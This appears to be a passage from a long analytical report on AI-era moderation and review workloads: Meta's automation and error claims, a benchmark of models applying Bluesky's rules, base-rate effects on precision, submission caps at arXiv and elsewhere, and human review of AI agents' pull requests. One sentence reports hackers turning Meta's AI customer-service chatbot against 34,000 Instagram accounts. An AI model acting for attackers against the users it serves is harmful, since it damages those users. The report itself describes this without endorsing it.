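The detectors' worst result is for Turkish, where people agreed most, and one of their best is for Spanish, where people agreed least. The opposite would be expected if ambiguity were the main obstacle. Eight languages are too few to establish a pattern, and the agreement scores also cover the distinction between offensive and neutral tweets. But the comparison suggests that some of the weakness comes from the detectors themselves, which better training data could improve.

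Ambiguity still adds to the cost of moderation, since a team that needed one reader per tweet instead of three could be a third of the size. A platform could save some of that money by using one reader for clear cases and three for doubtful ones, if it could tell which were which. But when reviewers disagree about values, extra readers can only show which view is more common, and the platform still has to decide what its rule should be.

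## Letting machines make the decisions

In the Twitter simulation, people read every tweet before the platform acted on it, so the cost of moderation rose in step with the number of tweets. If software closes cases without human review, human time no longer limits how many a platform can handle. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, checked about 49 posts a minute against a social network's full policy. That is 2,940 an hour, equal to the output of 245 reviewers from the earlier examples, who need five minutes per item, or about 16 of the Indian moderators, who had 19 seconds. A platform that needs more capacity can rent more computers instead of recruiting and training people.

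A program's mistakes also follow a different pattern from people's. Suppose a new slang phrase appears in 5,000 harmless posts. If reviewers misread it one time in five, they wrongly remove 1,000 of them. A program that misreads it may remove nearly all 5,000 within minutes, and will continue removing such posts until somebody notices. A second check also helps less when the same program does it. Two people who are each wrong in 10% of cases, with unrelated errors, are both wrong in only 1%, but a program that checks its own work will probably repeat most of its errors. However, one correction to the program fixes the problem everywhere.

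Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026).

### Meta's change of course

In January 2025 Meta was cutting back on automation. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", in a post quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta kept scanning for serious violations such as terrorism and fraud, and relied more on users' reports for the rest. Mistakes in the US then fell by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today pointed out that a company that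 removes much less will make fewer wrongful removals.

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would give more moderation work to newer AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. These systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In early tests, one caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it consistently outperforms existing methods.

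By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, reported a plan for models to take over more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content, which is different from replacing 90% of the staff, as Hutchinson's headline puts it.

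Meta laid off about 8,000 employees, a tenth of its workforce, in spring 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The layoffs included members of the integrity teams, which work on abuse and safety, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The number of contractors was already shrinking. One company in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Meta later cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents had underdelivered, as Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*.

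In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "really a mess" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said the systems misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that broke no rule. Users also found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

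### How both accounts could be true

Suppose 90% of human reviewers' mistakes concern posts in major languages and 10% concern posts in other languages. If the new systems make 20% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 50% more in the others, the total falls by 13% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). Employees who work on the other languages would see moderation get much worse even though total mistakes fell.

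It's also unclear what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose people make 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrong, and the new systems make 10% more correct removals, or 990. If the number of wrong removals falls by 13%, the systems make 87. If the *rate* of wrong removals falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, they make about 94, only 6% fewer than people made. If missed violations count as mistakes, wrongful removals could even have increased.

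heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the numbers come from internal tests. Meta didn't specify in its statement which humans the models beat, and a contractor who has 19 seconds per item is much easier to outperform than an expert with five minutes.

To judge between the two accounts, outsiders would need results for models and reviewers on the same randomly chosen items, including items nobody had reported. Meta would have to publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and type of violation, with the correct answers set by people who don't know which decisions came from a machine. It would also need to publish how often a person reviews an appeal and how those appeals end.

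Meta does publish one relevant series, its estimates of precision, which it produces by having people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, the figures were around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

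That is decent evidence against a general collapse in accuracy during the first months of the change, and Instagram may have improved. But the series combines decisions made by the new models, older software and people, and it ends about five months before the Guardian's article. Precision also leaves out missed violations, and because Meta defines it for content, it may not count wrongly banned accounts.

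The estimates of missed violations have a different problem. Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models for the drop. In March, Meta had also announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove the nudity and check the samples for what remains, they could miss the same posts at both steps, and the published prevalence would be too low. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a sample labelled only by people would show whether it has.

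### How much other platforms automate

An automation rate depends on what the platform counts. If software removes 900 spam posts and people decide 100 user reports, machines have made 90% of the decisions but handled none of the reports. Meta's 50% seems to refer to review work that people used to do, so it would exclude everything older software was already removing.

EU filings are just as hard to compare, because platforms don't label automated decisions consistently. TikTok's reported precision of 97.6% shows how often its software is right when it acts, but not what share of TikTok's decisions the software makes.

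In those filings, automated precision was 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. The figures Meta gave for all its removals worldwide were lower, at just over 90% and 87%. This doesn't prove that Meta's software is more precise than its reviewers, because software usually gets the clear cases and people get the rest, and moderation in the EU may be better than elsewhere.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, divides the work between software and people by type of violation. Its moderation service mainly uses nine labels, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Software applies six of them, including those for pornography, graphic media and self-harm. People apply the other three, which cover rudeness, intolerance and threats.

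### Testing models on Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky's public data to build ModerationBench, a test of how well general-purpose AI models can apply a real platform's rules. They drew 1,000 posts at random from 1.14 billion published between March and December 2025. They then added 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets.

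Two of the researchers independently judged whether each post was unsafe under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81, but none of them was a professional moderator.

The models then received each post's text and images, along with Bluesky's definitions, principles and detailed rules. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

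| Posts | Judged unsafe | Bluesky's own system | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 1.00 / 0.12 | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.67 |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.97 |
| Similar but unlabelled | 34.6% | flagged none | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.88 |
| Verified organisations | 0% | flagged none | flagged none | flagged none | flagged none |

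The study's main measure is *F*₁, which combines precision and recall into one number:

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system scored 0.22. Bluesky's system made no false flags but caught only about three of the roughly 25 unsafe posts. Gemini caught about two-thirds, but almost half of its flags were wrong. With so few unsafe posts, the margin of error on Gemini's recall is nearly 20 percentage points either way, and its recall lead over GPT-5.6 is about two posts. The other sets contain many more unsafe posts, so their scores are more reliable, although Bluesky's score on the third set was zero by design.

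Models flagged roughly half as many posts when they had the specific rules as when they had only the definitions of the labels. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations, did worse than the general-purpose models. It flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations when it used its own categories, while the ordinary model it was built from flagged 2% using Bluesky's policy.

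The benchmark compares models with a deployed system in which software and people share the work, not with moderators reading the same posts, so it can't confirm or refute Meta's 13% figure. It also leaves out video, audio and the rest of the conversation, and newer models may score higher.

### Why most removals can be wrong

With the same instructions, Gemini's precision was 55% on random posts and 88% on posts that Bluesky had labelled. It was higher on the labelled posts because five-sixths of them were unsafe, not because Gemini judged them better. The table implies that Gemini wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless posts in the labelled set, many of which were presumably borderline, compared with about 1.5% of those in the random set.

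Let *p* be the prevalence of violations, *r* the recall, and *f* the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the program wrongly flags. Then:

precision = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose a program catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts. The table shows the results when it scans a million posts.

| Prevalence | Violations | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Share of removals that are wrong |
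|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 2.7% (unsafe posts on Bluesky) | 27,000 | 24,300 | 9,730 | 29% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 0.29% (hateful tweets) | 2,900 | 2,610 | 9,971 | 79% |
| 0.075% (about the level of nudity on Facebook) | 750 | 675 | 9,993 | 94% |

The program is equally good in every row. (Meta measures prevalence by views, so the last row only illustrates the scale.) To be right about nine in ten of the tweets it removes as hateful, the program could wrongly flag only about one in 3,400 harmless tweets.

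Platforms have two ways around this. They can let software act only on posts it scores as almost certain violations, which is probably why Bluesky's system had perfect precision in the random set but missed nearly all violations. Or they can use it on reported items, where violations are much more common. If half of the reports are valid, 99% of the removals by the program in the table would be correct. In practice it would do somewhat worse, because harmless posts that people report tend to look more like violations than other harmless posts do, as Gemini's results on the labelled set suggest.

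Cheap content generation can lower precision even if nobody uses it to break rules. If harmless posts double while violations stay the same, the program makes twice as many wrong removals and no more correct ones. If 1% of posts were violations before the increase, the share of its removals that are wrong rises from 52% to about 69%.

### Arguments for and against automation

Speed is the strongest argument for automation. On Facebook, removals prevented only about a fifth to a third of the engagement that posts would have received, mostly because they came too late. When a decision is made within a minute, almost none of the audience has seen the post yet. Automation is also cheaper. Running Gemini over the 4,000 benchmark posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents a post, while a moderator on $20 an hour who reads 100 tweets an hour costs 20 cents a tweet. At Gemini's price, checking all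 1.14 billion Bluesky posts would have cost about $14 million.

Machines are also consistent. When Majumdar and colleagues changed how much of the policy they gave a model, 95–96% of its decisions stayed the same. Two users who post similar pictures are therefore more likely to get the same decision from a model than from two tired reviewers, although that decision may be wrong.

Automation can spare workers from seeing distressing material, and Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content as a task for its new systems. People should spend less time in total viewing such content, though some of the workers spared will have lost their jobs. The reviewers who remain could have worse days, because a higher proportion of the cases they receive will be severe.

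The evidence on languages is weak on both sides. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, but a system can process a language without moderating it accurately. The employees who complained about languages other than English gave no error counts. APC, a digital rights network, warns that mistakes in South Asia can contribute to violence offline and points to Meta's past failures in such regions, but those failures happened when people did more of the work. In a language with few or no reviewers, an imperfect model may be an improvement.

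Context is a clearer weakness. A reply that looks rude on its own may be a joke between friends, and most Reddit moderators at least sometimes leave the queue to check the context. A platform could give a model the whole conversation, but ModerationBench didn't test whether that would help. More context won't resolve every case either. Two of the study's researchers reviewed posts on which Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed, and their agreement on which decision was better was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27.

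The most serious objection to letting machines decide is that users can struggle to get a decision reversed on appeal. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Identity documents and a complaint to a federal regulator didn't help, and Meta restored the accounts only after The New York Times intervened, according to Constantin.

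Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases don't show that the new models make more mistakes, but they still show that Meta's appeals process can fail people who did nothing wrong. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken, and people with a grievance are more likely to sign.

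### The work left for people

Even if software decides every ordinary case, people still have to write the rules, hear appeals and check samples of the software's decisions. Each of these tasks can develop a backlog.

Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and about 26,000 in Meta's. When they asked Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions on posts Bluesky had labelled, it cited only half of Bluesky's 177 rules. Models also disagreed about what some of the rules meant. Where one model called a post rude and another called it safe, the two human judges agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Someone on the policy team has to choose an interpretation. Such choices come up far less often than reports, but a hurried one does much more damage because software applies it to every similar post.

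Appeals are much more numerous. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. If one in 20 of those removals led to an appeal and each appeal took five minutes, the appeals would occupy about 390 reviewers working six hours a day on decisions. At a precision of 90%, Meta also made nine correct removals for every wrong one. If only one in 100 of those led to an appeal, Meta would need another 700 reviewers. Most people in the queue would have broken a rule, and the wronged users would have to wait behind them.

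A platform can shorten that queue by letting software decide the appeals too, but a model similar to the one that made the first decision will tend to repeat its mistakes. EU law bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. But supervisors who have only a few seconds for each case may approve nearly everything the software suggests.

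The audit queue grows with the number of systems to check, even if the number of posts stays the same. The audit in the earlier example took 2,400 hours to cover all 24 official EU languages, and a platform would have to repeat it whenever it changed its model. Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so as fewer people make ordinary decisions, auditors may also have to supply more of the new training examples.

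## Limiting what enters the queue

Patent offices, journals and complaint desks used to need few intake limits, because writing a submission took effort. People send something in when the likely reward is greater than the cost of preparing it. If *q* is the chance of success, *V* the value of succeeding and *c* the cost of preparation, they submit when:

*q* × *V* > *c*

The effort of preparing a submission used to keep numbers down and deter most hopeless submissions before anyone had to read them. Suppose success is worth $1,000 and a submission takes $200 of work. Only people who think they have more than a one-in-five chance will bother. If AI cuts the cost to $10, a chance of just over one in a hundred is enough. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the jump to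 AI-assisted drafting.

The effort of writing a submission was never a fair filter, because it also stopped people who had a good case but little time or poor command of the language. AI now helps these people too. The rules that institutions are adopting to replace that filter also exclude some people with good cases, though in different ways.

### Caps per person

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and volunteer moderators check each submission first. Before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains. Monthly submissions then doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a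 fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result, according to Gault (2026).

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. In the rule's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

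That is 4% more than in September, but the cap may still have reduced submissions. A cap per person limits the heaviest submitters, but the total also depends on how many people submit. Suppose that, out of 40,000 papers a month, 500 people each sent ten. A cap of two removes 4,000 papers, or 10%. If everyone else's submissions keep growing at just under 3% a month, the average rate of the past two years, the total returns to 40,000 in less than four months. Moderators could still be better off if the blocked papers were the ones that took up most of their time.

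The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them.

Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Counting rejected papers is reasonable, since moderators spend time on them too. The second objection is harder to dismiss. A researcher whose automated laboratory produces three good papers a month has to hold one back, and arXiv saves only the few minutes a moderator would have spent checking it.

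STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Few researchers submit more than five papers to one conference, so the cap stops only extreme cases.

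### Fees, deposits and required evidence

Patent offices charge extra for large applications. The European Patent Office charges a fee for every page after the thirty-fifth and for every claim after the fifteenth, a claim being a numbered statement of what the inventor wants to protect. Naito cites research showing that after the office introduced its excess-claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where an office charges for claims but very little for length, descriptions have been getting longer for two decades. Applicants respond to the fees, but some of the work moves to the parts of the application that remain free.

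A strict limit can face legal challenges. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that entitled applicants to 25 claims, up to five of which could be independent of the others. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

A refundable deposit separates good senders from bad ones better than a flat fee. Suppose each report requires a $40 deposit, which the sender gets back if the report is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time loses an average of $4 per report, and someone who is right 5% of the time loses $38. But reviewers still have to check every report, and if the organisation keeps the deposits from rejected reports, it has a reason to reject more.

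Institutions can also require evidence that a submission has already been reviewed. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, as The Decoder reported. A moderator can confirm an acceptance much faster than they can judge a long article, but the journal's unpaid referees now have to do the judging.

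Evidence saves reviewers time only if they can check it faster than they can check the claim itself. curl received a false report with an invented debugging record, which made the report slower to reject. STOC requires a video of an author explaining each paper. This should discourage people who don't understand their own submission, but someone has to spend time watching the videos.

### Identity checks, past records and suspensions

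Caps and bans work only if people can't easily come back under another name. curl's maintainers found that people they had banned could open new accounts the next day. Naito calls identity checks and caps inseparable, since a check alone doesn't restrict volume.

arXiv used to accept an academic email address as sufficient proof from new authors. In January 2026 it began requiring an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop, according to Gault. Submissions reached a record that September anyway. Without the two rules there might have been even more.

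A service can also rank reports by each sender's past accuracy. The plain share of correct reports is unreliable for someone who has sent only one or two, so the service might treat everyone as if they had already sent ten reports of average quality:

estimated valid share = (10*a* + *v*) / (10 + *n*)

Here *a* is the average share of valid reports among new senders, *n* is the number of reports this person has sent, and *v* is how many of them were right. If *a* is 15%, about the long-run figure at curl, a newcomer starts at 15%. Five correct reports raise the estimate to 43%, and five wrong ones lower it to 10%. The weakness is that if other people's generated reports pull *a* down to 5%, an honest first-time reporter also starts at 5%.

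Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then to stop processing that person's submissions for a reasonable period. Husovec reads the Act as forbidding caps meant only to limit workload. If he is right, suspension is the main intake limit available to large platforms in the EU.

Suspending people who send manifestly unfounded notices is a weak limit on well-written reports. A groundless notice that takes an hour to disprove may not be *manifestly* unfounded, so a sender could file hundreds and remain within the rules. Platforms must publish how many suspensions they impose, but each counts the same whether it stops a program that sends 10,000 notices a day or a neighbour with a grudge who sent twenty. A low count may mean that few people abuse the system, or that an overloaded team never reads enough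 of anyone's notices to see a pattern.

### Trusted flaggers

Article 22 of the DSA gives notices from trusted flaggers priority over those from ordinary users. National regulators accredit each trusted flagger only for particular kinds of illegal content, and it must be independent of the platforms and publish an annual report. Regulators can withdraw the status if a flagger's notices are imprecise or poorly supported.

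In late 2025, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven of the EU's 46 trusted flaggers for *There is literally zero funding*, then held a workshop with staff from five of those organisations. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. None received extra money for the role, although the workload was increasing. At one, staff took turns flagging, depending on who had time.

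For each report, staff find the violation, save evidence, write the notice, log when the platform confirms receipt and return later to see whether the content is gone. Platforms also limit the size of each report. One interviewee could report only ten web addresses at a time, through a link that expired after an hour, and another said that Meta accepted 20 per submission. An organisation that finds 600 illegal posts would have to submit 60 reports under the first limit or 30 under the second. Before the DSA, the second interviewee's organisation could send its reports by email. These caps slow down the organisations that regulators have already judged most reliable.

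Trusted flaggers also do some of the reviewing. One hotline received 90% of its reports through a public online form. If its staff discard the groundless reports, the platform gets a shorter and better queue, but the hotline pays for the work. Platforms can't easily fund that work, because the hotline had to show that it took little or no money from them.

Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that the status makes platforms act faster and more often, but their interviews can't show by how much. Participants disagreed about whether to measure removal times from when they submit a report or from the platform's confirmation, and one thought the EU's public database contained fewer than ten of the dozens of reports their organisation had filed. The researchers didn't interview platforms or regulators.

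Some flaggers use AI tools to scan for suspect content and have people check the results. As the tools improve, the same staff may be able to send many more notices, and priority helps less when more of the queue has it. Causes get no priority if no organisation has the resources to apply on their behalf. One interviewee knew of groups that hadn't applied because the role is unpaid.

### Capping the load and charging in time

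Naito favours limits on intake because of his proof about compound growth. He proposes a design that would hold down reviewers' workload without anyone judging a submission's content first.

It begins with a score based on features that a program can count. For a patent application these might be the number of claims, the length and the number of cited references. The program divides each by the median for past applications, preferably from before AI was common, to get *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. With equal weights, the score is:

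*S* = max(1, *x*₁) × max(1, *x*₂) × max(1, *x*₃)

An application at or below the median on every feature scores 1, and one at twice the median on all three scores 8. Values below 1 count as 1, so an applicant can't offset a large number of claims with a short list of references.

The institution then caps the hours its reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Because the cap applies to actual hours, it protects reviewers even when the score poorly predicts the work involved.

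A submission enters the queue directly if its sender has a verified identity and has not used up a personal allowance, and if the submission scores no more than a set threshold. Otherwise, the sender must first wait at an office that checks their identity at the start and the end. The wait is a fixed base time, multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold if the score is above the threshold. With a base of two hours and a threshold of 1, the application that scored 8 requires a 16-hour wait, which the sender can split into several sessions. The office then issues a code that admits that one submission.

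Naito derives four requirements for any such route past the cap:

1. It must not judge content. People can learn to fool software that does so, and human judges would use up the time that the cap protects.
2. It must not take more reviewer time as more submissions use it.
3. Senders must pay with the time of a verified person. A fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other people.
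4. Each submission must carry its own cost, so that nobody can clear a thousand with one payment or certificate.

Waiting meets all four, but he offers it only as proof that a single mechanism can, and he doesn't recommend it. He would have journals and private platforms start with identity-based caps, the score and a limit on review hours.

Capping reviewers' hours doesn't keep the queue short. If demand exactly fills those hours today and grows by 30% a year, the same hours will cover 27% of demand after five years and 7% after ten. The institution then has to use longer waits, quotas or a lottery to turn the rest away, or let the backlog grow.

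In Naito's simulations, the full design lasted until year eight in the median case, a median gain of three years over hiring and training alone. That gain depends on how long the score works before applicants learn to keep it low without making their submissions easier to review. Naito assumed that the effect would take between 5 and 50 years to fade. If it fades within about six, the design outlasts hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations, however well it worked at first. He has no data to support the assumed range and concedes that applicants might adapt within one or two years. Language models can already shorten a document to a set number of pages while keeping its scope, so one or two years seems more likely.

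The three-year gain also depends on capping total submissions at twice their initial level. arXiv's rule doesn't guarantee that, since any number of new people may submit. When Naito dropped the assumption of a cap, the median gain fell to one year. But if individual submissions don't become harder to review, a firm cap on their number is enough, and the median gain is at least 16 years.

### Who gets shut out

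Someone harassed by hundreds of accounts may need to send more reports in one evening than a cap allows. They probably have no record of past reports and may be unable to pay a deposit.

Naito replies that a right to submit isn't a right to immediate processing, and that an overloaded institution already rations its attention through delays and hurried reading. Reviewers who are short of time may also rely on a sender's reputation, which hurts newcomers most. The reply works well for patents, because the filing date protects the inventor's place however long the examination takes. It is much weaker for the harassment victim, who suffers during the wait. A platform could count all reports about one incident as one, or reserve some review capacity for first-time senders. But anyone who can easily create new accounts will fill the reserved places, so reserving capacity requires an identity check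 that some victims will not want to go through.

Rich senders can pay under either system. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60, which deters someone whose mass-produced filings are worth $50 each. But a company that expects $10,000 from a filing will hire people to wait. In Naito's example, where the score is twice the threshold, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter such a company. Naito accepts this because the company's costs still grow with the load it imposes. Sending 100,000 extra submissions would take 200,000 hours of waiting, or about 100 people working full time for a year. One clear advantage of fees is that an institution can spend them on more reviewers, while time spent waiting helps nobody.

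Checking identity documents in person makes fake accounts much harder to use. Borrowed identities remain a problem, especially if people can wait remotely. Each one still takes hours of somebody's time under Naito's design, but it takes almost none under a plain cap, and co-authors on arXiv can lend their identities openly. Waiting is also harder for disabled people and those who live far from an office. Hardship waivers would help, if the institution limits how many each person can use.

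Some cases can't wait. The design would exempt them by formal type, such as an emergency application to a court, so nobody has to judge their content. That works when a false claim of urgency is easy to detect. When senders choose the label, as curl's reporters did, reviewers have to spend time checking it, which is the time the second requirement is meant to protect.

### Why child-abuse reports need different rules

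Delaying a paper sets its author back days or weeks. When curl closed its queue for a month, unreported flaws stayed in the program, but several people often find the same flaw, so if one report was lost, there was a fair chance that someone else would make it. A report of child abuse, however, may be the only one anyone makes about that child.

A cap per sender would also be badly aimed. Nearly all of the CyberTipline's reports come from companies, which have a legal duty to send them. A cap would affect the largest companies first, whether or not their reports were useful. A score based on countable features could be worse, because a report with 500 files would rank as a heavy burden and face a long delay, although it may concern a more dangerous offender than a report with one file.

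Identity checks, deposits and waiting would discourage reports from children who have been abused and from people who come across abuse material by accident. EU law lets people leave their names out of these reports. Restricting reports from the public would also save little work because there are so few of them.

Requiring evidence is more promising if the requirement applies only to companies. Amazon could have checked the matches from its training-data scan before reporting them. At one minute each, almost 1.1 million checks would have taken about 18,300 hours, or just over four hours for each of the 4,376 reports it later confirmed. Amazon could do this work more easily than NCMEC could. If NCMEC had instead refused every report without a file or location, it would also have lost the 4,376 confirmed reports.

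Checking reports before sending them takes time, so a company should be able to send a report immediately if a child may be in danger at that moment. NCMEC escalated only about one report in 400 in 2025, which is few enough to exempt from checking first, but the company has to recognise those cases before it has checked them properly.

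## Applying the findings to human review of AI output

Amazon could have checked its matches before reporting them because it ran the scan that produced them. A company whose AI system answers customers, writes code or takes actions on a computer has the same advantage. It decides how much the system produces and usually how many people check the results.

### Where the comparison with moderation holds

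People who check AI output have much the same problem as moderators. A model writes an answer in seconds, but a person may need minutes to verify it. Harmful outputs are usually rare, so checkers spend most of the day approving acceptable ones, and people tend to overlook things they seldom see. Many errors also go unreported. For example, a customer may believe a wrong but plausible answer about a refund.

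The largest difference between content moderation and review of AI output is who controls the volume. Naito limits his overload argument to fields where anyone may submit. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, for example, because the institution controls the caseload and better supervision may keep pace with it. An operator whose AI system produces more than its reviewers can handle could slow the system down, though pressure from customers and competitors may make that difficult. If the operator opens the system to the public without limits, users set the volume and this difference disappears.

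Moderation queues also rely on victims and bystanders to report harm, but errors in AI output often have no victim or bystander who notices them. If a model wrongly marks down a job application, the applicant sees only a rejection. A flaw in generated code may hurt nobody until the program fails a year later. An operator that waits for complaints will mostly hear about errors that are easy to see.

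A single model's errors also tend to repeat, as errors in automated moderation do. A model that gets a tax rule wrong can give the same wrong advice to everyone who asks about it. But once a reviewer finds one case, the operator can search the model's logs for the others.

### AI-written code

Some of the best public records of people checking AI output come from software projects. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code with little supervision, submits its work as a pull request, which a developer normally reviews before merging it into the project. In September 2026, 110 million pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's first draft, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reported the figures the day GitHub's *Octoverse*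 (2026) came out.

These numbers imply that pull requests of all kinds rose from about 108 million in March to as many as 275 million in September, or about two and a half times as many. At that pace, the total grows by 30% in less than two months, compared with a year in the earlier examples. Many of these requests belong to personal projects where nobody else reviews the changes, so they don't add to anyone's queue.

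*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging, and had left 6.9% open when data collection ended. Requests from OpenAI's Codex got a decision in a median of less than an hour, but the average was about 19 hours. For Devin and Copilot, the medians were 9 and 13 hours, and the averages were more than 80 hours. Most requests got an answer within a day, but a minority waited much longer. These times exclude the roughly 2,300 requests that were still open.

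Fast decisions could mean that people approve agents' code without looking at it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written requests. But for 40.1% of agent requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

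Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since a project might start to require a review for every agent request while each reviewer grows less careful.

The evidence on discussion conflicts too. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' pull requests attracted less discussion, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from humans. Bots also comment on pull requests, so a raw comment count can overstate human attention.

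None of these studies measures how often AI-written code is defective. The closest figure is the 21.6% of requests that projects closed, but maintainers also close requests that duplicate other work or add features they don't want, and the code they merge may still contain bugs. Measuring a defect rate would require testing a random sample of the merged code.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, also concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved. If every change used to take the same human time, removing people from 12% of them would let the same staff handle only about 14% more changes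 (1 / 0.88). The gain is larger if AI also shortens the human part of the other 88%. Steering a change is different from reviewing it, so the 88% figure shows how much the company still depends on people but doesn't measure how carefully they check AI output.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

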